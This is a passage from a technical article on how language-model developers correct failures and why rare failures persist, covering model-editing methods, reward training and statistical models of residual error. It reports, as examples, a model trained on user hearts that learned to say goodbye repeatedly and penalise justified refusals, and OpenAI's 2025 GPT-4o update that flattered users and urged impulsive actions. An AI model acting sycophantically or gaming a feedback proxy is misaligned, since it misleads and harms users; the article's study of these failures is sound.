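| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase meant about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and scored lower on safety. The model that predicted hearts sometimes penalized justified refusals.

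Hearts are also a poor guide to particular failures. A query type that comes up a hundred times a day would get about one heart every ten days. For most rare queries, the reward is a guess based on other conversations. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and a friendlier tone there is little evidence that the model gives the right drug dose.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

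OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

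OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the user metrics look good.

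This failure was frequent, but the usual signals did not detect it. A system that looks for answers with many thumbs-down ratings will miss bad answers that users enjoy, however often they occur. Comparing versions on live users has the same weakness if it relies on the same ratings.

### Automatic revisions and human approval

Developers can also automate corrections that people make by hand, such as adding a line to a prompt. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes agents that run experiments on recommender systems. The software groups repeated failures by details such as the error message, and a repair agent then reads examples and proposes a limited change to a prompt or an automatic checker. If the change is to a checker, the software can replay old inputs, including some that had worked before, with and without the change. A person approves the change before release, and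 the software then checks whether the same failure returns.

Other systems divide the work differently. In *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which produces reports on high-performance computing, a person accepts or rejects each proposed change, without rewriting it, before the automatic tests. Ten of 15 candidates passed all the release conditions. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) retrains small models on clusters of failures, after setting aside those that training can't correct, such as failures caused by an ambiguous input. It restores the previous version if a new one does worse. In *AURA* (2026), agents diagnose failures in recommender systems, but a named person is responsible for every change that goes live.

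Prompt changes need this caution because a sensible instruction can improve one behaviour and damage another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing each change offline, then releasing it to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and reversing it if results get worse. This should catch common regressions. But on a service with a million queries a day, even the largest such trial covers only 200,000 queries, so a query type that makes up 1 in 10 million would probably not appear.

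*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) sets two conditions for when a change can safely go live without a person's approval. The platform making the change must have kept the old version, and it must have measured how well its automatic checker agrees with a trusted one. Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, whose platform revises customers' agents automatically. On that platform, changes to prompts, tools and skills can qualify, while changes to a model's weights need human approval. Cursor updates Composer's weights every few hours and relies on automatic tests, so companies evidently disagree on how much approval is necessary.

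There is a strong case for measuring the checker. Uniphore used a language model to score whether a set of training examples was diverse enough. In one setup, the model returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common source task supplied a third of the examples or over four fifths. It returned the same score after Wang and Qi removed all information about this imbalance from its instructions. The system reported no errors. Replacing the general instruction with a numerical rule solved the problem.

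Wang and Qi also tested three approved prompt changes on 50 simulated airline-service tasks. Restoring a saved prompt brought back the original behaviour, but asking a model to write a new prompt that undid the change did not. While the changes were live, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. The average success rate hardly moved because 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success.

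## How far does one correction reach?

An average score can hide most of what a correction does, as in the airline-service tests. To learn which queries a correction affects, a developer has to test the queries whose answers should change separately from those whose answers should stay the same.

Suppose the town of Millbrook has replaced its mayor, Anna Cole, with David Reyes, and a developer corrects a model that still names Cole.

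| Test | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correction works on the original query | Who is the mayor of Millbrook? | David Reyes |
| It carries over to rewordings | Who's in charge at Millbrook town hall? | David Reyes |
| It carries over to consequences | Which party does Millbrook's mayor belong to? | Reyes's party |
| It leaves other answers alone | Who was mayor of Millbrook in 2019? | Anna Cole, as before |

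Researchers who study model editing, which means changing particular facts in a trained model, call the four rows reliability, generalization, portability and locality (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*). A stored reply to the exact question would get the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. A model that answered "Reyes" to every question about Millbrook's mayor would get the 2019 question wrong.

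Locality tests are often easier than the 2019 question. For example, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pairs a correction about the husband of the photographer Grete Stern with a question about the age of a London clock tower. An edit could damage many other facts about Stern and still pass this test.

### Direct changes to the weights

A developer can correct a fact by changing some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. ROME, a method from 2022, looks for the layers where the model seems to store a fact and changes the weights there. MEMIT extends it to many facts at once. Such a layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers representing the text so far, by a matrix of weights W. ROME adds a small matrix built from two vectors, u and v, so the result becomes

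Wx + u(v · x)

The number v · x is large when the input x points strongly in the direction of v, and zero when the two are perpendicular. ROME sets v to respond to the subject, here Millbrook, and u to push the answer towards Reyes. The edit therefore affects every query whose internal representation points far enough along v. No list of these queries exists, so the developer can identify them only by testing.

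### External memories

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and keeps corrections in a separate memory, which the software uses when a new query resembles a stored one. SERAC (2022) uses a trained classifier to decide whether a stored correction applies. If one does, a smaller model answers the query. GRACE (2023) compares the query's internal representation with stored ones and substitutes a stored value if the distance is within a set radius.

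Like the similarity threshold of a semantic cache, the radius trades off missed rewordings against false matches. GRACE's scope was very narrow. In a test on Llama-3-8B by Yang and colleagues, it scored 99.8% when the test question had the same wording as the correction. Putting a general instruction before the question reduced the score to 41.2%, even with lenient scoring. However, GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged after 1,000 edits.

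### Patches in plain language

Developers can also state the scope in words. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote corrections such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of their system estimates the probability g(x) that the condition holds for the input x. Another part makes a new prediction I(x) using the consequence. The system combines this with the original prediction f(x):

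g(x) I(x) + [1 − g(x)] f(x)

If the condition almost certainly doesn't hold, the original prediction stays nearly the same. Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial examples, some with invented words such as "wug" whose meaning appeared only in the patch. This kept the model from ignoring the patch and guessing from the rest of the sentence.

The model was T5-large, used to classify restaurant reviews as positive or not. On reviews containing slang, the patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. The patched model also got all the control sentences right, including one where police find a bomb at the restaurant. Simple search-and-replace rules lowered accuracy on the control sentences to 88.1%.

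Murty and colleagues compared the patches with fine-tuning on labelled reviews. For slang, 16 examples were enough to match the patches, but the fine-tuned model did much worse on the control sentences, presumably because it had learned that "bomb" is a positive word. On reviews that mention star ratings, fine-tuning needed over 100 examples to match the patches.

The system did not always estimate reliably whether a patch's condition held. In a task about whether two people were married, six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone. All seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9, because the system applied only the most relevant patch to each input and usually ranked them correctly. It had to check every patch for every input, so the amount of computation rose with the number of patches. Murty and colleagues also expected the system to do badly on new kinds of patches, such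 as ones that require counting.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. When Murty and colleagues simply put the patches in T5's prompt, accuracy on the slang control sentences fell to 70.1%, but current chat models follow such instructions much better. The letter-counting line in Claude 3.7's system prompt was such a patch, and the model itself had to recognise when the condition applied.

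### Early scores and realistic tests

Early papers on model editing often reported success rates close to 100%. Yang and colleagues tested six methods on questions that three open models had answered wrongly, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The methods averaged about 96% under the usual scoring but 38.9% under realistic conditions.

The usual scoring gave the model a lot of help. The test software supplied the correct earlier tokens as the model produced each token of its answer, a technique called teacher forcing. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the software supplied "Horacio" before the model produced the surname, even if the model would have started with the wrong first name. The software also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model added afterwards.

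ROME's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model generated until it stopped on its own. Some edited models repeated the correct name over and over, while others added a false statement. One answer gave the right date for April Fools' Day but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

Newer methods do better but still score lower without teacher forcing. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit scored 96% with teacher forcing and 78% for exact matches without it. UltraEdit dropped from 90% to 59% on the same comparison.

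Gu and colleagues then turned each corrected question into a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options. The edited models chose the new answer much less often than their usual scores suggested. For example, a model that answered "DC Universe" when asked directly chose its old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits often change a model's output without replacing the stored answer. The format may also matter, since it puts the old answer in the prompt, but users do this too, for instance when they ask whether Anna Cole is still the mayor.

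### Consequences that do not follow

When one fact changes, others usually go out of date. For example, when Lionel Messi moves to another football team, the league he plays in and his country of residence may change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test set of such cases, with about 19 to 27 follow-up questions per edit. The questions covered logical consequences, combinations of facts, alternative names, and related facts that should stay the same.

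Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only follow-up questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method called MEND averaged only 38–66% accuracy on the follow-up questions across the models and groups of facts. The edited models usually answered correctly when a question used an alternative name, but they often failed when it asked about a logical consequence of the edit.

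Accuracy on logical consequences was much lower for popular subjects. For ROME on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, it was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for randomly chosen ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because the model knows more related facts that would have to change. Correcting a head query could therefore leave more contradictions than correcting a tail query.

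The best method put the new fact in front of the question, starting with "Imagine that", and left the model itself unedited. It beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA. The models are old, but supplying facts as text has also done better in more recent tests.

### Damage from successive edits

A company that corrects errors as they come in will make many edits to the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the success rate under realistic testing fell to about 9% on average. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached about 40%. Later edits also undid earlier ones. In a smaller test with MEMIT, the first 20 corrections worked well but deteriorated as the researchers added more.

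Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with external memories in 2026. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The first number in each cell is the score after a single edit, and the second is the score after successive edits. The unedited model got 15.5% on the unrelated questions, so an edit without side effects would also score 15.5% on them.

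| Method | Original query | Rewordings | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 36% → 1% | 42% → 0% | 18% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% → 46% | 24% → 35% | 9% → 8% | 13.5% → 8% |
| GRACE | 31% → 38% | 3% → 3% | 4% → 4% | 15.5% → 15.5% |
| SCR | 85% → 90% | 84% → 90% | 42% → 45% | 15.5% → 15.5% |

SCR stores each correction as ordinary text, retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the model's input. It was the best method by a wide margin, though it still got more than half of the consequences wrong. Unlike weight edits, it also slows every answer, because the system has to search the stored corrections and the model has to process more text.

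Some edits damaged more than the model's factual knowledge. After ten ROME edits, its average accuracy on mathematical reasoning had dropped by only 2.7 percentage points, but after a hundred it was close to zero. AlphaEdit, which limits interference with existing knowledge, barely affected reasoning.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If c is the size of the change that an edit causes in one direction, and s is the typical variation in that direction, the relative change is

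R = |c| / s

If s is 10 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a change of 0.01 is 0.1% of the normal variation in the first and ten times the normal variation in the second. If 100 edits of this size push in the same direction, the relative change is 100 times larger. A large R in a weak direction does not necessarily affect the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis to test. Larger values of R were associated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, but the association was not significant for AlphaEdit.

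Other new methods have not removed the problem. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes a method called RoSE, whose overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40. *HiEdit* (2026) ran 8,000 single edits in a row and found that, on one dataset, competing methods with good scores on unrelated questions (locality) got them largely by failing to make the edits, since a method that changes nothing would have perfect locality.

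All of these tests used fairly small open models, and those used for weight edits had at most 20 billion parameters. The results are strong evidence against using current weight-editing methods to correct thousands of rare facts one at a time. They are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning at a large company, which mixes corrections with much other training data.

### Published failures and fresh ones

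Companies may also correct the failures that critics publish but leave similar ones uncorrected. In 2020, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus published an article on GPT-3's failures at common-sense reasoning, along with a larger set of test prompts. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong.

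In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning the whole set on text-davinci-002, the newer of the two models in the dispute over whether people were rewriting GPT-3's answers.

| Year | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2020 tests used about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings. The answers in 2022 were less bizarre, but the success rate rose by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. Some correct answers also became wrong. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that six frogs minus two plus three makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

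Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Some of those prompts could also have succeeded on a second try by chance. If every prompt had a 45% chance of success, rerunning six failures on an unchanged model would give four or more successes about a quarter of the time. This calculation overstates the effect of chance, because some prompts are harder than others, but six prompts chosen because they had failed are too few to measure progress.

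Half of the published prompts still didn't get a fully successful answer in the retest, which is some evidence that OpenAI had not corrected them one by one. The retest can't show whether the improvements extended to fresh prompts, because Davis and Marcus didn't write any. A better test would pair each published failure with a new prompt of the same kind and similar difficulty, and run both on the old and new models. If the published prompts improved much more than the new ones, the corrections were probably narrow.

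### Widening a correction by cause

Developers can make a correction cover more queries by working out why a query failed and generating new examples that target the same cause. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a system that automates this. Forge runs a model on a set of tasks and has another model describe the cause of each failure, leaving out task-specific details. It then groups failures with the same cause, revises the prompt, and generates new examples once revisions stop helping.

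An agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five but missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Later, the agent had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo. It accepted only two of ten, for the same reason. Forge recorded both failures as "incomplete paginated search". Sorting by topic would probably have separated them.

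Forge generates four kinds of example from each cause. The table shows the examples it generated after a model gave an actor's professional name, Michael J. Fox, when the expected answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox.

| Kind | What the new question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the correction applies in a new setting | The full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
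| Negative: the correction should not apply | The professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary: one changed detail reverses the answer | The professional name of the actor in the original question | Michael J. Fox |
| Stress: the correction applies despite distractions | The full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

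The negative and boundary examples teach the model where the correction should stop. Without them, it might learn to always give people's full names. For letter counting, a positive example could be a question about the letters in "cranberry", and a negative one could be a question about how many syllables "strawberry" has. A separate checking agent rejects examples that have wrong answers or don't match the intended cause. In the four tasks that Yuan and Qian examined closely, between 73% and 98% of attempts produced an accepted example.

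Forge was tested on eight benchmarks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The average score was 55.7% with the original prompts and 64.2% after revising the prompts alone. Adding examples helped only when they addressed the failures. Examples generated from random training tasks lowered the average to 62.4%, while examples guided by failure cause raised it to 68.2%. Using the four kinds raised it further to 72.2%.

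Adding the examples to the data used to train the model's weights also raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points with the same number of training steps. The benchmarks had known answers, so Forge didn't have to find failures in live traffic. Forge generates more examples for causes with more observed failures, which again gives frequent problems priority. Still, a rare query can benefit if it shares a cause with common ones.

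### Narrow and broad scopes

If a correction fixes the answers to a fraction a of traffic and breaks the answers to a fraction b, the overall failure rate F falls by a − b. A narrow correction keeps b small but misses related rare queries, while a broader one can fix those but may also break answers that were right.

When a correction fixes a single rare query, even tiny side effects can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the query accounts for 1 in 10 million of all queries. The correction makes F worse if it breaks more than 1 in 10 million other answers, and no ordinary test can rule this out. If a developer checks 10,000 typical queries and finds no broken answers, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the benefit.

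A correction that fixes every failure with the same cause is more valuable, and it becomes possible to test whether it does more good than harm. The 10,000 letter-counting questions from earlier together make up 0.1% of traffic. A correction that fixes them all is worthwhile if it breaks less than 0.1% of traffic, and the same check of 10,000 queries would probably reveal damage on that scale.

Facts like the name of Millbrook's mayor are less suited to this approach because, as with birthdays, correcting one does not help with the others. A developer could train the model to warn users that its information about local officials may be out of date, which would affect answers about thousands of towns. But if the training is too broad, the model will also express doubt about mayors it used to name correctly.

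## Why do rare failures remain when the frequent ones are fixed?

Even if every correction fixed every wording of the failing query and broke nothing else, many rare failures would remain, because a developer can only correct a failure after it has happened to somebody. The number that remain depends mainly on how the overall failure rate is divided among the types of failing query.

### Correction at first sight

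Let λᵢ = pᵢfᵢ, the fraction of all queries that belong to type i and fail. (Here λ is a rate, whereas it was an expected count in the calculation of flagging thresholds.) Assume that these rates stay constant, that queries arrive independently, and that the developer notices the first failure of each type and permanently fixes that type.

Type i is still uncorrected after N queries only if none of them produced a failure of that type. The probability of this is (1 − λᵢ)^N, and an uncorrected type adds λᵢ to the failure rate. The expected residual failure rate is therefore

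R(N) = Σ λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)^N

Before any corrections, N is zero and R equals the overall failure rate F. The table shows how much a single type contributes after a million queries, for types of different sizes.

| Rate of the type | Chance it is still uncorrected | Expected failures per billion later queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 368 |
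| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 1 |

The developer has almost certainly corrected the frequent types, and each of the rarest types causes few failures. The largest expected contribution to the failure rate comes from a type with a rate λ of about 1 in N, which is frequent enough to matter but could easily have gone unnoticed so far. The exact maximum is at λ = 1/(N + 1), where the contribution is at most 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. M types therefore leave an expected residual failure rate of at most M/(eN).

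Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived the same bound for faults in conventional software, using running time instead of the number of queries. A developer who can estimate the number of faults at release can use the bound without knowing how often each one occurs. The bound is pessimistic because the residual rate reaches it only if all the faults have the same rate and that rate is the worst one for the time elapsed. Bishop and Bloomfield found it about four times too high for faults whose rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude.

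They compared the bound with several sets of failure records. In an experiment on programs with 31 known faults, the time to the next failure was mostly longer than the bound required. For telephone switching equipment in the field, they assumed there were 50% more faults than the known number, and the equipment sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound. Both results support the theory, although the second depends on a guess made after many of the faults had been found.

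These systems had between 31 and a few hundred faults. For a language model with 1,000 failure types, the bound on the residual failure rate after a million queries is 0.04%. With 5 million types, the bound is over 100%, so it is uninformative.

### Fifty types and five million types

Suppose a model has 50 failure types that each occur in 1 in 10,000 queries, and 5 million that each occur in 1 in a billion. Each group makes 0.5% of queries fail, so F is 1%. Over the next million queries, the developer fixes each failure type the first time it appears.

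| | 50 frequent types | 5 million rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures of each type, if uncorrected | 100 | 0.001 |
| Types corrected | 50 | About 5,000 |
| Reduction in the failure rate | 0.5 percentage points | 0.0005 percentage points |
| Residual failure rate | Almost 0 | 0.4995% |

The developer makes a hundred times as many corrections in the second group and gets a thousandth of the benefit, so correcting one frequent failure helps as much as correcting 100,000 rare ones. After the first 50 corrections, the model still fails about half as often as it did at the start, and almost nothing the developer does next will noticeably change that rate.

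Halving the remaining 0.5% would take about 690 million queries and 2.5 million corrections. A service that handles a billion queries a day receives that many in less than a day, so a shortage of traffic is not always the main obstacle. The developer would also have to recognise and correct 2.5 million different failures. If the developer examined only 1% of the traffic, collecting the failures would take about 69 days.

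Missed failures have the same effect as unexamined traffic, as with flagging thresholds. If graders or user reports catch only a fraction r of failures, N in the formula becomes rN, so more traffic hardly helps with failures that almost nobody recognises.

### Waiting for more sightings

Developers usually want to see a failure several times before they correct it. If the developer in the example waits for a second sighting, they still correct all 50 frequent types within the first million queries, but only two or three of the 5 million rare types instead of about 5,000. If they wait for ten sightings, they will almost certainly correct no rare types in that time, because a type with a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 10 billion queries to produce ten failures.

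In general, if the developer corrects a type after k sightings, the residual failure rate is

R(N) = Σ λᵢ × P(fewer than k failures of type i in N queries)

One type can then contribute at most k/N. For k = 10, the actual maximum is about 5.8/N, 16 times the maximum when a type is corrected the first time it is seen.

Bishop and Bloomfield's simpler formula for hard-to-diagnose faults multiplies their original bound by d, the number of failures needed for a correction. The formula fits a system in which each failure has a 1 in d chance of leading to a correction. A system that corrects a type only after d failures can leave more failures behind, because no type gets corrected early by luck.

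### Failure rates that follow a power law

Real failures are unlikely to fall into two groups with equal rates. A common way to model a long tail is a power law. Rank the types from most to least frequent, and suppose that the type at rank r has the rate

λ(r) = C/r^s

where C is a constant and s is above 1, so that the rates add up to a finite total. The residual rate follows in three steps:

1. After N queries, the developer has corrected most types with a rate above 1/N. Setting C/r^s equal to 1/N gives the rank where this stops, r* = (CN)^(1/s).
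2. Adding up the rates of all the types beyond r* gives approximately C/(s − 1) × r*^(1 − s).
3. Substituting the first result into the second shows that R(N) is proportional to N^(−(1 − 1/s)).

The cut-off at r* is only approximate, but replacing it with the exact survival probabilities gives the same power of N.

If s is 1.25, the power is −0.2, so each halving of the residual failure rate multiplies the traffic needed by 2⁵ = 32.

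| s | Traffic needed to halve the residual rate | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 16 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 1,024 times |

Progress is slow because rarer types are more numerous. At s = 1.25, types that are ten times rarer are about 6.3 times as numerous, so together they cause 63% as many failures as the more common ones. Each tenfold increase in traffic therefore reduces the residual failure rate by only 37%. If the developer corrects every failure for a year, they will have made over a hundred times as many corrections as on the first day, but the residual rate will still be about 31% of what it was after that day.

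A power law has infinitely many types, so the bound M/(eN) doesn't apply to it. Bishop and Bloomfield mention an even worse theoretical case, with infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction never lower the failure rate. The value 1.25 is only an illustration, and the failures of a real language model may not follow a power law.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A developer can estimate how much a round of corrections would leave behind before making any of them. The method requires a log of N queries collected while nobody was correcting failures. If n₁ is the number of failure types that occur exactly once in the log, then

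estimated rate of failure types not yet seen = n₁/N

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which also underlies Kalai and colleagues' bound for rare facts. *STADS* relates that Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his assistant I. J. Good.

To see why it works, remove one query from the log and check whether it is a failure whose type appears nowhere else in the log. If so, that query would have been a new failure to someone who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every query finds n₁ such cases out of N. The algebra gives the same result, since the expected value of n₁/N is

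Σ λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)^(N − 1)

which is R(N − 1), the residual rate after correcting every type seen in N − 1 queries. With a large log, one query makes no practical difference.

In the example with 5 million rare types, a log of a million queries would contain about 4,995 types seen once. The estimate would be 0.4995%, which is correct to four decimal places. Chance variation in n₁ would typically move it by about 0.007 percentage points.

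The log has to come from a period when failures were not being fixed. If each type of failure is fixed the first time it appears, even a frequent type occurs only once in the log, so all 50 frequent types would look rare. That would barely change the estimate here, but it could change it a lot in a system with many frequent types and few rare ones.

False alarms are a more serious problem. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers and each false alarm looks like a separate type, the estimate will be about 1.5%, three times the true value. Counting different wordings of one type as separate types also inflates n₁.

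A developer can use the same count to check how heavy the tail is. If the estimate is 0.5% for a random tenth of the log and 0.32% for the whole log, a tenfold increase in traffic has reduced the unseen failure rate by 37%, as a power law with s = 1.25 would predict. A much larger drop would mean that correcting more failures is likely to lower the failure rate substantially soon.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as an attempt to find a new species. If no test has exposed an error, any remaining error belongs to an undiscovered species, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is at most the chance that it finds a new species.

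A language model developer who has observed no failures could count query types in the same way. But the bound would be very loose, since most new types of query get good answers. It also applies only to inputs drawn as the log was, so a bound from a log of typical queries doesn't cover an attacker's queries.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extrapolates the risk to tests not yet run by estimating how many types remain undiscovered. A standard estimate divides the square of the number of types seen once by twice the number seen twice. In the example above, about 5,000 types appear once and two or three appear twice, so the estimate would be roughly 4 to 6 million. That is close to the true number, but it depends on two or three chance repeats. The estimate also tends to be too low when rates vary widely.

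### Software faults at IBM

The best-known data on frequent and rare software faults come from a 1984 study by Edward Adams, who spent several years tracing failure reports for nine widely used IBM products, including operating systems and database software. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his data. The table shows averages over the nine products, with times in years of use by one user.

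| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups account for 61.6% of the faults that IBM had to fix but only 2.9% of the failures that users would experience. The two most frequent groups account for 1.4% of the faults and 53.7% of the failures. The average fix in the frequent groups therefore prevented about 800 times as many failures as the average fix in the rare groups. The distributions were very similar across the nine products.

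Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent defects, which people found early in a product's life. For most defects found later, he thought a typical user would do better to install a fix only after the defect caused trouble, partly because fixes could introduce new defects.

Cobb and Mills used the data to argue for testing software on a random sample of expected use. They calculated that this would increase the time between failures 21 times more effectively than tests designed to cover every path through the program, which are as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. This is a good argument if all failures do equal harm, but testing this way leaves the rare faults in place.

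The tail of IBM's faults was lighter than the power law with s = 1.25. Each row of the table has a rate about 3.2 times lower than the row below it. Among the three most frequent groups, each step up the table brings about 2.5 times as many faults, as s = 1.25 predicts. Further up, the growth slows, and the rarest group has only 1.2 times as many faults as the row below it. Some of this slowdown may be an artefact, because Adams worked from failure reports, and many faults that occur once in 5,000 years would not yet have produced a report.

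If language model failures followed IBM's distribution, fixing the frequent ones would solve most of the problem, and the rare ones could safely wait unless they were unusually harmful.

### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks road traffic may have a much heavier tail. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical cars that both meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

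After a billion miles of testing, the first car has encountered every surprise about ten times, and with luck its developers have fixed them all. The second car has encountered only 1% of its surprises. Its developers have fixed about 1,000 problems, ten times as many as the first car's developers, but those fixes increase the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

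Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary on his blog, he warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the car and fixing each failure. The car would also have to recognize when a situation is new and cope with it. Simulation alone doesn't remove the ceiling, because it only tests situations that someone has thought of.

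The example is a thought experiment. In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more confident in his later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He thinks the useful question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible.

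Many of his edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, and the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined.

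Chat queries are often new combinations too, but many, like the letter about a broken boiler, are nearly as easy as familiar ones. A question about whether someone can take two medicines together is closer to Koopman's example, because medicines that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A heavy tail of queries therefore produces a heavy tail of failures only to the extent that unusual combinations change the right answer.

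Koopman also points out that larger fleets meet more edge cases. A chatbot with more users does too, even though the extra traffic helps the developer find failures. At s = 1.25, doubling daily traffic eventually lowers the residual rate by only about 13%, so failures per day still rise by about 74%.

Adams's data and Koopman's example fit the same formula for R(N) but lead to opposite conclusions about how much risk the rare failures carry. Finding out which one a language model resembles more closely requires measurement. Roughly 60% of WildChat queries have no near match, which suggests a long tail of traffic but doesn't show how failures are distributed within that tail.

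### Shared causes

The basic model treats every type separately, which is too pessimistic when one correction can fix many types. Suppose the 5 million rare types in the example come from 5,000 causes, with 1,000 types behind each. Each cause produces failures in 1 in a million queries. If the developer corrects each cause the first time it produces a failure, about 3,160 corrections during the first million queries lower the failure rate by 0.32 percentage points. Correcting types separately took more corrections and lowered the rate by less than a six-hundredth as much.

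Correcting a shared cause fixes the rare failures it produces only when the correction reaches the whole cause, and many of the weight edits described earlier failed even on rewordings of the corrected query. It also doesn't help with isolated facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The tail of rare failures can therefore shrink quickly at first, as the developer corrects shared causes, and then more slowly once mostly unrelated facts remain.

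### Faulty corrections

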